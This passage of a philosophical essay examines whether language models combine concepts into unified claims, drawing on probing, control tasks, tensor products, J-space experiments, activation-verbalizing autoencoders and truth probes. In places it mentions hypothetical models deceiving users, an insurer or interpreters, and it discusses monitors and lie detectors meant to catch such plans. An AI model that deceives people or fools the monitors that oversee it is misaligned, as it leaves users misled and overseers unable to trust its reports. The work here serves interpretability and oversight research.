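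If the two claims about the doctor and the nurse are just two sets of worlds, the view doesn't seem to explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can believe one can also believe the other. Stalnaker can answer that the state inside the thinker may have parts even though its content has none. Maps are like this. A map has parts, and moving one of them changes what the map represents, but it doesn't contain a subject, a verb and an object. Chalmers mentions the map-like representations that mice have of places, whose contents he thinks we could specify as sets of worlds or as spatial structures. If networks are similar, finding representations of the doctor and the nurse in an activation shows how the network encodes its information, but not whether the content has corresponding parts.

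### Solving for beliefs

Stalnaker's definitions fit interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that, on this view, what goes on inside the system is not directly relevant. A model might write the nurse's discharge letter, book the nurse a check-up and name the nurse when asked who was ill. If the best explanation of this behaviour is that the model believes the doctor treated the nurse, it does believe this. The interpreter ascribes the belief as a whole, so there is no question of what joins its parts.

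Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson's interpreter, who has only facts about behaviour, with David Lewis's, who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis's interpreter can therefore examine internal mechanisms. Davidson also assumed that the subject's beliefs are mostly true. Lewis qualified this assumption because he thought we should ascribe the mistakes that we would have made with the same evidence and training. On Lewis's principle, a model trained mostly on the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains could have a false belief about brains, and not just produce a faulty output.

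Whether language models meet interpretationism's conditions is unsettled. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that models represent the world, but they hold that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. Behaviour in games suggests that the outputs may be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence as inconclusive.

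### Thought logging

Chalmers's programme, propositional interpretability, adapts Lewis's project to computers. The interpreter works out a network's attitudes to propositions from its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and from relevant facts about its environment. Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, a system that would list these attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess-playing system contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A log for a hospital assistant might record a judgement that the doctor treated the nurse, followed by the goal of booking the nurse a check-up.

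To produce such a log, we would need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers groups the existing theories around two principles:

- **Information:** a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of evolution or training.
- **Use:** a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour that it drives are directed at.

Theories that explain a representation's content by the information it carries work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories that explain content by how the representation is used handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate, so many theorists now combine the two. Interpretability methods divide in the same way, since researchers use probes to test what a state correlates with and interventions to test what it does.

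Chalmers illustrates the limits of use with an experiment in which researchers edited a model's stored information so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which is the kind of wider effect one would expect from a claim. But when prompted to complete a sentence about what a tower in Rome is called, the model didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower". If a claim's unity lies in how it is used, a state that produces only some of the right effects is at most partly unified.

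Chalmers defends the use view only in part. He says a system can have attitudes to propositions without being built around them, and he says he doesn't require a language of thought. But when he discusses sparse autoencoders, he expects researchers will have to find out how representations of concepts combine into representations of propositions, and he considers the tags behind propositional probes one possible route.

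### Four standards and one claim

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a model's internal state is enough like a belief to be usefully called one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein examine internal states because a model's behaviour provides so little evidence of belief. We can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but this is hard to do with a model, which can't collect winnings and may have no desire for them.

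Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about claims that the model should know and whose truth we can check. Otherwise it couldn't help explain why the model performs well. Nobody can check "The doctor treated the nurse" on its own, so a test would need reports that establish who treated whom. It would also have to vary the roles, because if doctors did the treating in every true item and nurses in every false one, a probe could score perfectly by detecting that a doctor was the agent. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the general problem that other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in any usable set of examples.

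Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If a model takes "The doctor treated the nurse" to be true, its other readings should be as follows:

| Sentence | Reading |
|---|---|
| The nurse was treated by the doctor. | True |
| The doctor did not treat the nurse. | False |
| The doctor treated the nurse or the porter. | True |
| The doctor treated the nurse and the nurse recovered. | True only if the model also takes the nurse to have recovered |
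| The nurse treated the doctor. | Either |

Coherence is the standard that bears most directly on unity. "The nurse was treated by the doctor" and "The nurse treated the doctor" mention the same people in the same order, but only the first has to agree with "The doctor treated the nurse." A reading that depended only on word order, or only on which concepts were active, would not reliably get both right. Coherence is also easier to test than accuracy, since we can check whether readings fit together without knowing which claims are true. But it is too weak to identify belief by itself, because readings that tracked truth in some other possible world would be just as coherent as readings that tracked actual truth.

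Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, so that a truth direction found with sentences about cities also works for sentences about doctors and nurses. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement on practical grounds. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would in some sense have beliefs, but researchers couldn't read its view of an unfamiliar claim. The requirement therefore has less to do with whether a particular state amounts to a claim than with whether researchers can read the model's beliefs.

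The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when determining its output, as a person relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined cases, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. Similarly, pushing "the doctor treated the nurse" towards falsity should affect whether the model books the nurse a check-up. This standard is hard to apply because the right effect depends on what else the model is doing. A model trying to deceive an insurer needs accurate information about who treated whom as much as an honest one does, but it will write something different.

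Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They report that large models were highly accurate and that pushing activations along the directions found by their probes reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They conclude that models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard philosophical accounts of belief. That is reasonable for accounts that require only states with roughly the right causes and effects. The coherence result matters most for the question of unity, because coherence is the standard that a mere list of concepts would be least likely to meet.

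### Too many interpretations

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises an objection that goes back to W. V. Quine. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all of a system's behavior equally well. If so, a thought log has no unique series of thoughts to record, and its entries depend on the interpreter's choices.

Suppose a model books a check-up for the nurse. It may believe that the doctor treated the nurse and want the patient to have the appointment, or it may believe that the nurse treated the doctor and want whoever gave the treatment to have it. If we ask the model who treated whom and it says that the doctor treated the nurse, we can keep the second interpretation by adding that the model wants to mislead us. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, observes that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.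 He concludes that interpreters need a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances.

According to the abstract, one can either impose stricter constraints of this kind or give up interpretationism. Chalmers partly gives it up by appealing to information. If the relevant state occurred in training when texts described doctors treating nurses, but not when they described the reverse, that counts against the perverse interpretation, however well it fits the behaviour. But this doesn't rule out every alternative, because a state that correlates with the doctor having treated the nurse will usually correlate just as well with the text *saying* so. Chalmers finds it hard to tell whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, although he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world. He also admits that nobody has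 a complete theory of content.

The objection is a more serious problem for thought logging than for unity. The rival interpretations of the check-up differ over which claim the model accepts, but on both of them it accepts a whole claim, in which one person treats the other. If we ascribed to the model only the concepts of a doctor, a nurse and treating, we couldn't explain why it booked the appointment for the nurse.

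### The wrong unit, and the interpreter's own thoughts

Some critics of Chalmers doubt that propositions are the natural unit for describing a network. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which would make a complete log of its standing beliefs infinite. The critics object that such a log would give the same description of a network that stores "the doctor treated the nurse or the porter" and retrieves it directly, and one that stores only that the doctor treated the nurse and works out the disjunction when asked. The two networks could behave differently in a new situation.

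Chalmers can restrict the log to attitudes that are active at the time, and he suggests adding a record of the mechanism behind each one, which would restore the distinction. He also accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but argues that attitudes are still worth ascribing because they supply reasons and capture generalisations that such a description misses. This is a good defence of ascribing attitudes, but it supports the view that claims are unified less than it seems to, because a summary can be useful even if no single state in the network corresponds to it.

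One could also object that interpretationism explains the unity of a model's claims by relying on the unity of the interpreter's, because anyone who ascribes the belief that the doctor treated the nurse must already be able to think it. Interpretationists can reply that what matters is which ascription would best explain the behaviour, whether or not anyone makes it. We can also describe the behaviour without mentioning a proposition, by listing which questions the model answers with "the nurse", which appointments it books and how these outputs change when a researcher alters an activation. If altering one state changes all these outputs together, as giving up the claim would, there is a reason to ascribe a single claim to the network, but if each output depends on a different state, the single claim may exist only in the interpreter's summary.

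## Does recovering the parts show that the model combined them?

All three views can accept that researchers recover a claim's subject, relation and object from a model's activations, but they differ over whether this shows that the model has combined them. The simplest reason for doubt is that a reader can recover the same parts from the printed sentence "The doctor treated the nurse", even though the page hasn't combined them into a judgment.

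### A probe for printed sentences

One might reply that print gives us only the words, whereas a probe on an activation can also tell us who did what. But a probe can recover roles from print too. Consider four sentences:

1. The doctor treated the nurse.
2. The nurse was treated by the doctor.
3. The doctor was treated by the nurse.
4. The nurse treated the doctor.

The doctor gives the treatment in sentences 1 and 2 and receives it in 3 and 4. Suppose we code each sentence as a list of ones and zeros, with one number for every combination of a word and a place. A linear probe then needs only four weights:

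score = doctor₇ + nurse₅ − doctor₅ − nurse₇

Here doctor₇ is 1 if "doctor" is the seventh word and 0 otherwise, and the other terms work the same way. The score is 1 for sentences 1 and 2 and −1 for sentences 3 and 4. The probe is perfectly accurate about who treated whom, even though no network is involved. The link between word positions and roles comes from the probe's training labels, not from the page.

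A probe on the last token may recover the parts of a claim, and even their roles, only because attention copied information about which word stood where to that token. Recovering them therefore doesn't establish that the network combined them.

The comparison has limits, because a page has no later layers, while a network's later layers may process an activation the way an English reader processes a page. The probe above would also fail on a sentence about a teacher and a student, since it has no weight for "teacher" as the fifth word. If a probe works for people who never appeared in its training data, it has detected more than a record of which words appear in which positions.

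### What control tasks can rule out

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised the general concern that an expressive enough probe, given enough training data, can learn any task from a representation that preserves everything about the input. Other researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own expressiveness as well as on the representation.

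To measure how much a probe can do by itself, they introduced control tasks. In the control for part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Their other task was to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically, as "doctor" depends on "treated". The control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A bilinear probe scores a pair of activations by multiplying their numbers together, and a multilayer probe is a small neural network.

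| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Multilayer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Grammatical dependence is closer to the structure of a claim, and there the multilayer probe did slightly better with the random rules than with real grammar. Hewitt and Liang also tested a network that kept ELMo's word representations but had random, untrained weights in the layers that relate words to each other. A bilinear probe still identified which word each word depends on 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 and 89.7 per cent for ELMo's two trained layers. A probe can therefore recover most of these relations even when the network has not learned to combine the words.

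*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. For roles, this is too strong. Suppose an activation contains one number for word order, +1 if the doctor comes first and −1 if not, and another for the verb's voice, +1 for active and −1 for passive. The doctor's role is then

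role = order × voice

with +1 for the one who treats and −1 for the one who is treated. A probe that can multiply would get every role right. It might still be bad at memorising random labels for words, so it would have high selectivity, although the network had kept order and voice separate. Control tasks of this kind can rule out that the probe memorised words but not that the probe did the combining.

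No weighted sum of order and voice gives the role, which is a good reason to use linear probes for this question. But a linear probe's success doesn't prove that the model combined order and voice, as the probe for printed sentences shows.

Researchers can also design a control for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will correct its answer. Early states corrected the answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label. For roles, the equivalent would be a random label for each combination of sentence construction and word order. If a probe learned those labels as easily as the real roles, its success with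 the real roles would not be evidence that the network had combined anything.

Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random labels for words, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's contribution. That seems right, because a probe that can easily read a word's identity from an activation can also easily learn a label attached to that word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representation. This measures how hard the property is to extract, but not whether the network uses it.

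### Whether recoverable constituents are causes

Philosophers debated a version of this question before anyone trained a large language model. Smolensky offered his tensor products partly as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that networks couldn't explain systematicity unless they implemented thoughts with parts. Fodor and McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990) that the constituents of a tensor product can be recovered from it but aren't really in it.

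1. Constituents explain systematicity only if they affect what the thinker does next.
2. Whenever a sentence occurs, its words occur too. The word "doctor" is physically present in "The doctor treated the nurse", so a mechanism can respond to it.
3. A tensor product can occur in a network without its constituents occurring. The network contains one pattern of activity, and the pattern for the doctor as agent is not a further pattern beside it.
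4. What doesn't occur can't cause anything.

The matrices for the doctor sentence illustrate the third step. The total is the sum of doctor ⊗ agent and nurse ⊗ patient, but it is also the sum of two matrices that correspond to nothing in the sentence:

```
[1 0]  =  [1 0]  +  [0 0]  =  [1 1]  +  [0 -1]
[0 1]     [0 0]     [0 1]     [0 0]     [0  1]
```

Nothing in the four numbers on the left favours one of these sums over the other.

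Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted to know why systematicity is no accident. They didn't think it was enough to show that someone could build a network that handles both doctor sentences, because someone could just as easily build one that handles only the first sentence.

Smolensky, in a 1995 reply, accepted that the causes in a network are the activities of its units and the strengths of its connections. He held that constituents can explain what the network does without being causes themselves. Suppose a network has to exchange the agent and the patient. It can do so by multiplying the matrix for any claim by a fixed matrix that swaps its columns:

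```
[1 0]  ×  [0 1]  =  [0 1]
[0 1]     [1 0]     [1 0]
```

The same weights work for any two people. We explain why by mentioning fillers and roles, though the network only multiplies and adds numbers.

In the 1990s, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that networks had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes a middle position, holding that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute their conclusion.

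The fourth step matters most, and it depends on what counts as occurring. When a force pushes a boat north-east, we readily say that its eastward component moves the boat east, even though there is only one force and we could have chosen other axes. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that this is a convenient way of talking about the single force. The argument seems unlikely to progress further without a test.

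Interventions provide one. On a common account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first while holding the rest fixed would change the second. This doesn't require the constituent to be a separate pattern. To replace the doctor with a porter as the one who treats, a researcher adds

(porter − doctor) ⊗ agent

to the activation. If the constituents are causes in this sense, the model should now answer "the porter" when asked who gave the treatment and still answer "the nurse" when asked who received it. The same change should also work in sentences with other verbs and other patients. Changing part of an arbitrary sum, such as the second one above, would usually disturb both answers. So there can be evidence for one way of dividing up an activation over another.

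Swapping binding IDs is an experiment of this kind, and so is Zhang and McCoy's patching, although their prompts asked only for the subject. In both, the answers changed roughly as predicted. These results show how certain trained networks work, not how every network must work, so they don't meet Fodor and McLaughlin's further demand. But we only need to know how a particular model works to find out whether it has combined the parts of a claim.

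### Roles inside and outside the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues designed their study to separate roles from word order. They wanted to know whether a monitor could detect dangerous plans using the J-space, the small part of an activation that consists of directions for words. A monitor that receives only a list of concepts couldn't distinguish a model planning to deceive the user from a user planning to deceive the model.

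Their sentences came in families of four, like the four sentences about the doctor and the nurse. In each family, a target person is the agent twice and the patient twice, and comes first once in each role. They used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four kinds of construction, with 2,400 sentences for each model. They trained linear probes on activations about three-quarters of the way through Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the last of which is the only one trained to follow instructions. At the last token of the sentence, the probes identified the target's role with the following accuracy, where chance is 0.50:

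| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything outside the J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |

The random subspace makes the comparison fair, because the J-space part of each activation combines only 16 directions, and any small part of an activation contains less information than the whole. The J-space still did no better than 16 directions chosen at random. Using probes that can multiply didn't help either. At the target person's own token, one of these probes scored 0.522 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B.

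In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the most active words in the J-space included "sentence", "noun" and "Passive". "Passive" helps identify who did what, but you can't tell from it alone without also knowing who came first in the sentence.

The figures for the whole residual stream count against the view that these models have only a list of concepts. Because later tokens can't affect earlier activations, the activation at the last token of the sentence is the same whatever question follows, so the information about roles is available before the question is asked.

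But these accuracies come from probes tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on, so they could reflect only a record of which word stood where. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the probes on a pair they hadn't seen, accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283 for the whole residual stream and was 0.320 for the J-space. The errors on the residual stream are systematic, since reversing that probe's answers would make it right 71.7 per cent of the time.

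The reversal affected every part of the activation, so Dawlah and colleagues attribute it to their probing setup. That is a good reason not to attribute it to the J-space, but it doesn't identify what went wrong in the setup. Part of the problem may be that the probe has to classify whether the *target* was the agent, and nothing in a sentence about a driver and a passenger marks either of them as the target. That would explain a score near 0.50, but not one so far below it.

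The test makes more sense at the target person's own token, because the activation there belongs to the person whose role is in question. At that token, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.594 to 0.644 for the whole residual stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space. This is some evidence of a role that is independent of the particular people and lies outside the J-space, but it is much weaker than the headline figures suggest. On Qwen3.6-27B, the random subspace scored 0.713 on this test and the whole residual stream only 0.594, probably because a probe given thousands of numbers overfits to the two pairs it trains on.

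### Changing the answer without changing the claim

Dawlah and colleagues also intervened on the model. After each sentence they asked it who had treated someone, and compared the probabilities it gave the two people as the next word. In their worked example, about a doctor and a lawyer, the logarithm of the ratio of the doctor's probability to the lawyer's averaged 8.56 when the doctor was the agent and −1.69 when the doctor was the patient. The gap G between these averages, 10.25, measures how strongly the answer depends on who did the treating.

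They then pushed the activation towards "the doctor is the agent" and, separately, towards "the doctor is the patient". Writing G₊ and G₋ for the gap after each push, their binding score is

binding score = −½ [(G₊ − G) + (G₋ − G)]

If a push only makes "doctor" a more likely answer, it raises both averages equally, so the gap stays at 10.25 and the score is 0. If the pushes instead made the model treat the doctor as the agent in every sentence, and then as the patient in every sentence, both gaps would shrink to 0 and the score would be 10.25.

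On Gemma-3-12B, the pushes moved the log-odds of the answer by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random push of the same size moved them by −0.01. The binding score was −0.014, compared with −0.031 for a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, so the real push had no detectable effect on binding. The results were similar on Gemma-3-27B-IT. On Qwen3.6-27B, the pushes had little effect on either the answer or the binding score.

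This result is a useful warning that an intervention can change a model's answer about a claim without changing how it represents the claim. The result is less surprising because the direction was chosen as the one along which a small change to the activation most increases the probability of one answer relative to the other.

The failure to change binding is also hard to interpret, because Dawlah and colleagues' check on the strength of their edits failed. Swapping the J-space components for "doctor" and "nurse" should have changed the other person's probability by at least 0.05. The largest change on any model was 0.0048, although swaps of this kind had often changed Claude's answers. Dawlah and colleagues accept that their direction may be unrelated to binding, or that the edit may have been too weak to affect it. The models may also determine who did what in earlier layers than the one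 the team edited.

Finally, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions and tested whether this reduced accuracy on questions about roles more than it reduced recall of which person matched a professional cue. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing these directions at the target person's token reduced accuracy about roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Recall remained high at 0.920, and removing random directions had almost no effect on binding. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy about roles fell only from 0.790 to 0.768. On Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 0.883 to 0.736, but recall also got worse, so they don't count this as damage specific to binding.

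They argue that the damage to Gemma-3-27B-IT proves their method can detect a role for the J-space, so the J-space must be irrelevant to binding in the other two models. But a method can work on one model and miss the same thing in another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the related point that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information. The same information may also be present elsewhere. The Gemma result does show that part of an activation can matter to how a model assigns roles even when a probe can't read the roles from it.

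### Decoders that write whole sentences

The J-lens can return only lists of words, while newer tools have the opposite problem and can return only prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of language models trained to turn activations into English and back. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

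If the verbalizer writes "The doctor treated the nurse", that doesn't show that the activation contained that claim, because the verbalizer is a language model and writes grammatical sentences whatever it receives. If the activation contained only a doctor, a nurse and a treatment, the verbalizer might well write that the doctor treated the nurse, because that is the more usual arrangement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began its training with summaries written by Claude, and used a penalty to keep its later output close to that style. They warn that it could "describe structure that is not actually present". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found this kind of problem in an earlier method, in which the describing model supplied most or all of the knowledge itself.

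The verbalizer's descriptions contain some invented details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that wasn't in the passage. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. We should therefore trust them least on details such as who did what to whom.

Rebuilding an activation accurately from a description doesn't settle whether the model combined the parts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pick out an activation without being true of it, much as "the man with the martini" can pick out someone who is drinking water. The list "a doctor, a nurse and a treatment" might let the reconstructor rebuild an activation nearly as well as a full sentence does. *Train the Model, Not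 the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, instead of judging the description as a whole.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference on one publicly released autoencoder by giving the reconstructor two descriptions and checking which produced the vector closer to the real activation. The original description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Compared with a version in which another model had made one claim false, it did so only 60.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 35, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

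Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, so some of his "true" versions may contain made-up claims, which would push the score towards 50 per cent. Still, the result suggests that the reconstructor is not very sensitive to single claims. One of his examples changes "trademark" to "copyright". A reversal of roles in a description could be harder to detect, since both versions would contain the same words.

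Better training may reduce the number of claims a verbalizer invents. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained a verbalizer to convey the range of activations that fit a description, not just a single best guess, and found that this limited the growth of false claims. But even a verbalizer that made no mistakes would not show that the original representation was unified, because the verbalizer could itself combine separate information about word order and voice into the right sentence.

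Editing the descriptions is more informative. When a description suggested that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed descriptions to say that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and the model gave more odd numbers. Both edits introduce a new concept, so a defender of the list view can attribute the results to that concept. Changing "the doctor treated the nurse" to "the nurse treated the doctor" would add no new concept, so if this edit reversed the model's answers about who treated whom, the effect would have to come from how the concepts were arranged.

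### What would shift each view

Someone who thinks that networks hold only concepts should change their mind if a probe trained on sentences about doctors and nurses can accurately identify roles for drivers and passengers, in constructions it hasn't seen. The score of about 0.6 at the person's token is some evidence of this transfer, but three pairs of people are too few. The concepts-only view would gain support if probes trained on many pairs still failed on new ones. That would suggest that the activation records words and places, and that the model works out the roles only when a question requires them.

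Researchers could test this by replacing the activation at the end of a sentence with the one from the role-reversed sentence, then asking the model who treated whom. If the answer reverses, the model uses roles it had already computed. If it doesn't, the model may be getting the roles from the earlier words. Dawlah and colleagues suggest a similar replacement to check the strength of their pushes.

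The view that roles make a claim predicts that changing a role in the model's representation will change its answers, as well as that probes can recover the role. Replacing the agent should change the answer about who gave the treatment but not about who received it, and the same change should work across many sentences. If probes kept finding roles that made no difference to any answer, that would count against the view, since the model would not be using the roles that researchers could read.

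Those who think a claim is unified by how the model uses it should base their judgment on whether one edit changes all of those uses together, even if nobody can decode the claim's parts. For them, a probe's success or failure at recovering the parts is weak evidence either way.

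## Does a truth reading depend on the whole claim?

Recovering truth might be a better test than recovering roles, because "Paris", "capital" and "France" are neither true nor false on their own. A probe that separates true statements from false ones therefore seems to need the complete claim, unless it can succeed by detecting a single word that happens to be more common in the true statements. The researchers' choice of statements determines whether a truth reading depends on the whole claim.

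### A crossed table

Take two cities and two countries, and combine them in every possible way:

| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of | true | false |
| Rome is the capital of | false | true |

Each city and each country occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one. Suppose that the activation at the end of a statement is a sum of separate contributions from its subject, relation and object. A linear probe's score is then a sum as well:

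score = s(city) + o(country) + c

Here s is what the subject adds to the score, o is what the object adds, and c is a constant that includes the relation, which is the same in all four statements. The two true statements have a combined score of

s(Paris) + o(France) + s(Rome) + o(Italy) + 2c

The two false statements have the same combined score as the two true ones, because they contain the same cities and countries. A successful probe would give both true statements scores above its threshold and both false ones scores below it, which is impossible if the two totals are equal. So if a linear probe gets all four right, something in the activation depends on which city goes with which country.

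Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use an argument of this form in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* to prove a result about one small network. The general version above extends their proof and is not a finding they report.

The argument still holds when each part is tied to its role. In a tensor product, Paris as subject contributes the same amount whatever the object is, so the totals are still equal. The argument also applies to a printed sentence coded as ones and zeros, with a separate number for each word in each place. Four weights were enough to read off who treated whom from this code, but because it codes each word separately, no set of weights could separate the true statements in this table from the false ones. A truth reading can therefore show something about a network that a role reading can't.

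However, a probe can reach high accuracy just by adding up separate contributions from the city and the country. Suppose Paris and France each add 1 to a statement's score, and Rome and Italy add nothing. The true statement about Paris and France then scores 2, the true statement about Rome and Italy scores 0, and each false statement scores 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe gets three of the four right. A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one. In this example it is 0.5.

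### What success would leave open

The argument applies only if the data are crossed. If a researcher makes false statements by pairing famous cities with obscure countries, the country's name alone indicates whether a statement is true. Using equal numbers of true and false statements doesn't prevent this, because each word also has to occur as often in true statements as in false ones.

A probe with thousands of weights could also learn four statements by rote, so researchers have to test it on cities it wasn't trained on. Another useful check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about which class an animal belongs to. On statements held back from training, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with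 1.0 for the trained model. These probes recovered almost nothing about truth from the random network, whereas Hewitt and Liang's probes recovered much of a sentence's grammar from a network whose upper layers were untrained.

Association is a more serious rival explanation. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, and a network might compute how well the two names fit. Such a signal would pass the crossed test, because it depends on the pairing, but it wouldn't represent whether a claim is true. It would be just as strong for "Paris is not in France" as for "Paris is in France" and, if it were symmetric, for "France is in Paris". If a text made two claims, a signal that something fits would not identify which of them was true.

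### The trouble with "not"

Negation separates truth from fit, and early truth probes failed on it. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four standards for belief, tested this method and one by Collin Burns and colleagues, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on affirmative statements, did not work on negated ones.

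In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with simpler and less ambiguous data. They used 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, 354 translations from Spanish, 1,980 "larger than" comparisons and 1,980 "smaller than" comparisons, along with negated and combined statements. They took activations from layer 13 of LLaMA-13B at the full stop. Within each simple set, true and false statements separated clearly along a line, but the direction from false to true sometimes differed between sets. The direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were roughly opposite.

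Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations and favoured the third. The model might have no truth direction, only features such as the size of numbers or the association between cities and countries. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others.

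Their main evidence against association alone was that probes worked on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were at least 92 per cent accurate on Spanish translations, and an association between Spanish and English words could not have come from data about numbers. To test whether the probes merely detected likely text, they trained other probes on passages that made no factual claims and ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These probes did badly on comparisons and on negated statements, where the true version is often less likely than the false one. They also moved a small group of activations along the truth directions, which made the model treat false statements in its prompt as true and true ones as false. Directions learned from both affirmative and negated statements about cities had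 more effect on the model's output than directions learned from affirmative statements alone.

This is good evidence against separate associations for each topic, but weaker evidence against a general signal of fit, meaning whether the model would predict the end of a statement from the rest. Such a signal could transfer between topics without being about truth. To rule it out, we need results on negated statements, where classifying by fit and classifying by truth give opposite answers.

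### Fit and truth as two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation by describing the activations with two directions instead of one. They approximated the activation for each statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a "polarity-sensitive" direction that reverses when the statement contains "not". Multiplying out the signs for four statements gives the following:

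| Statement | τ | p | τ · p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
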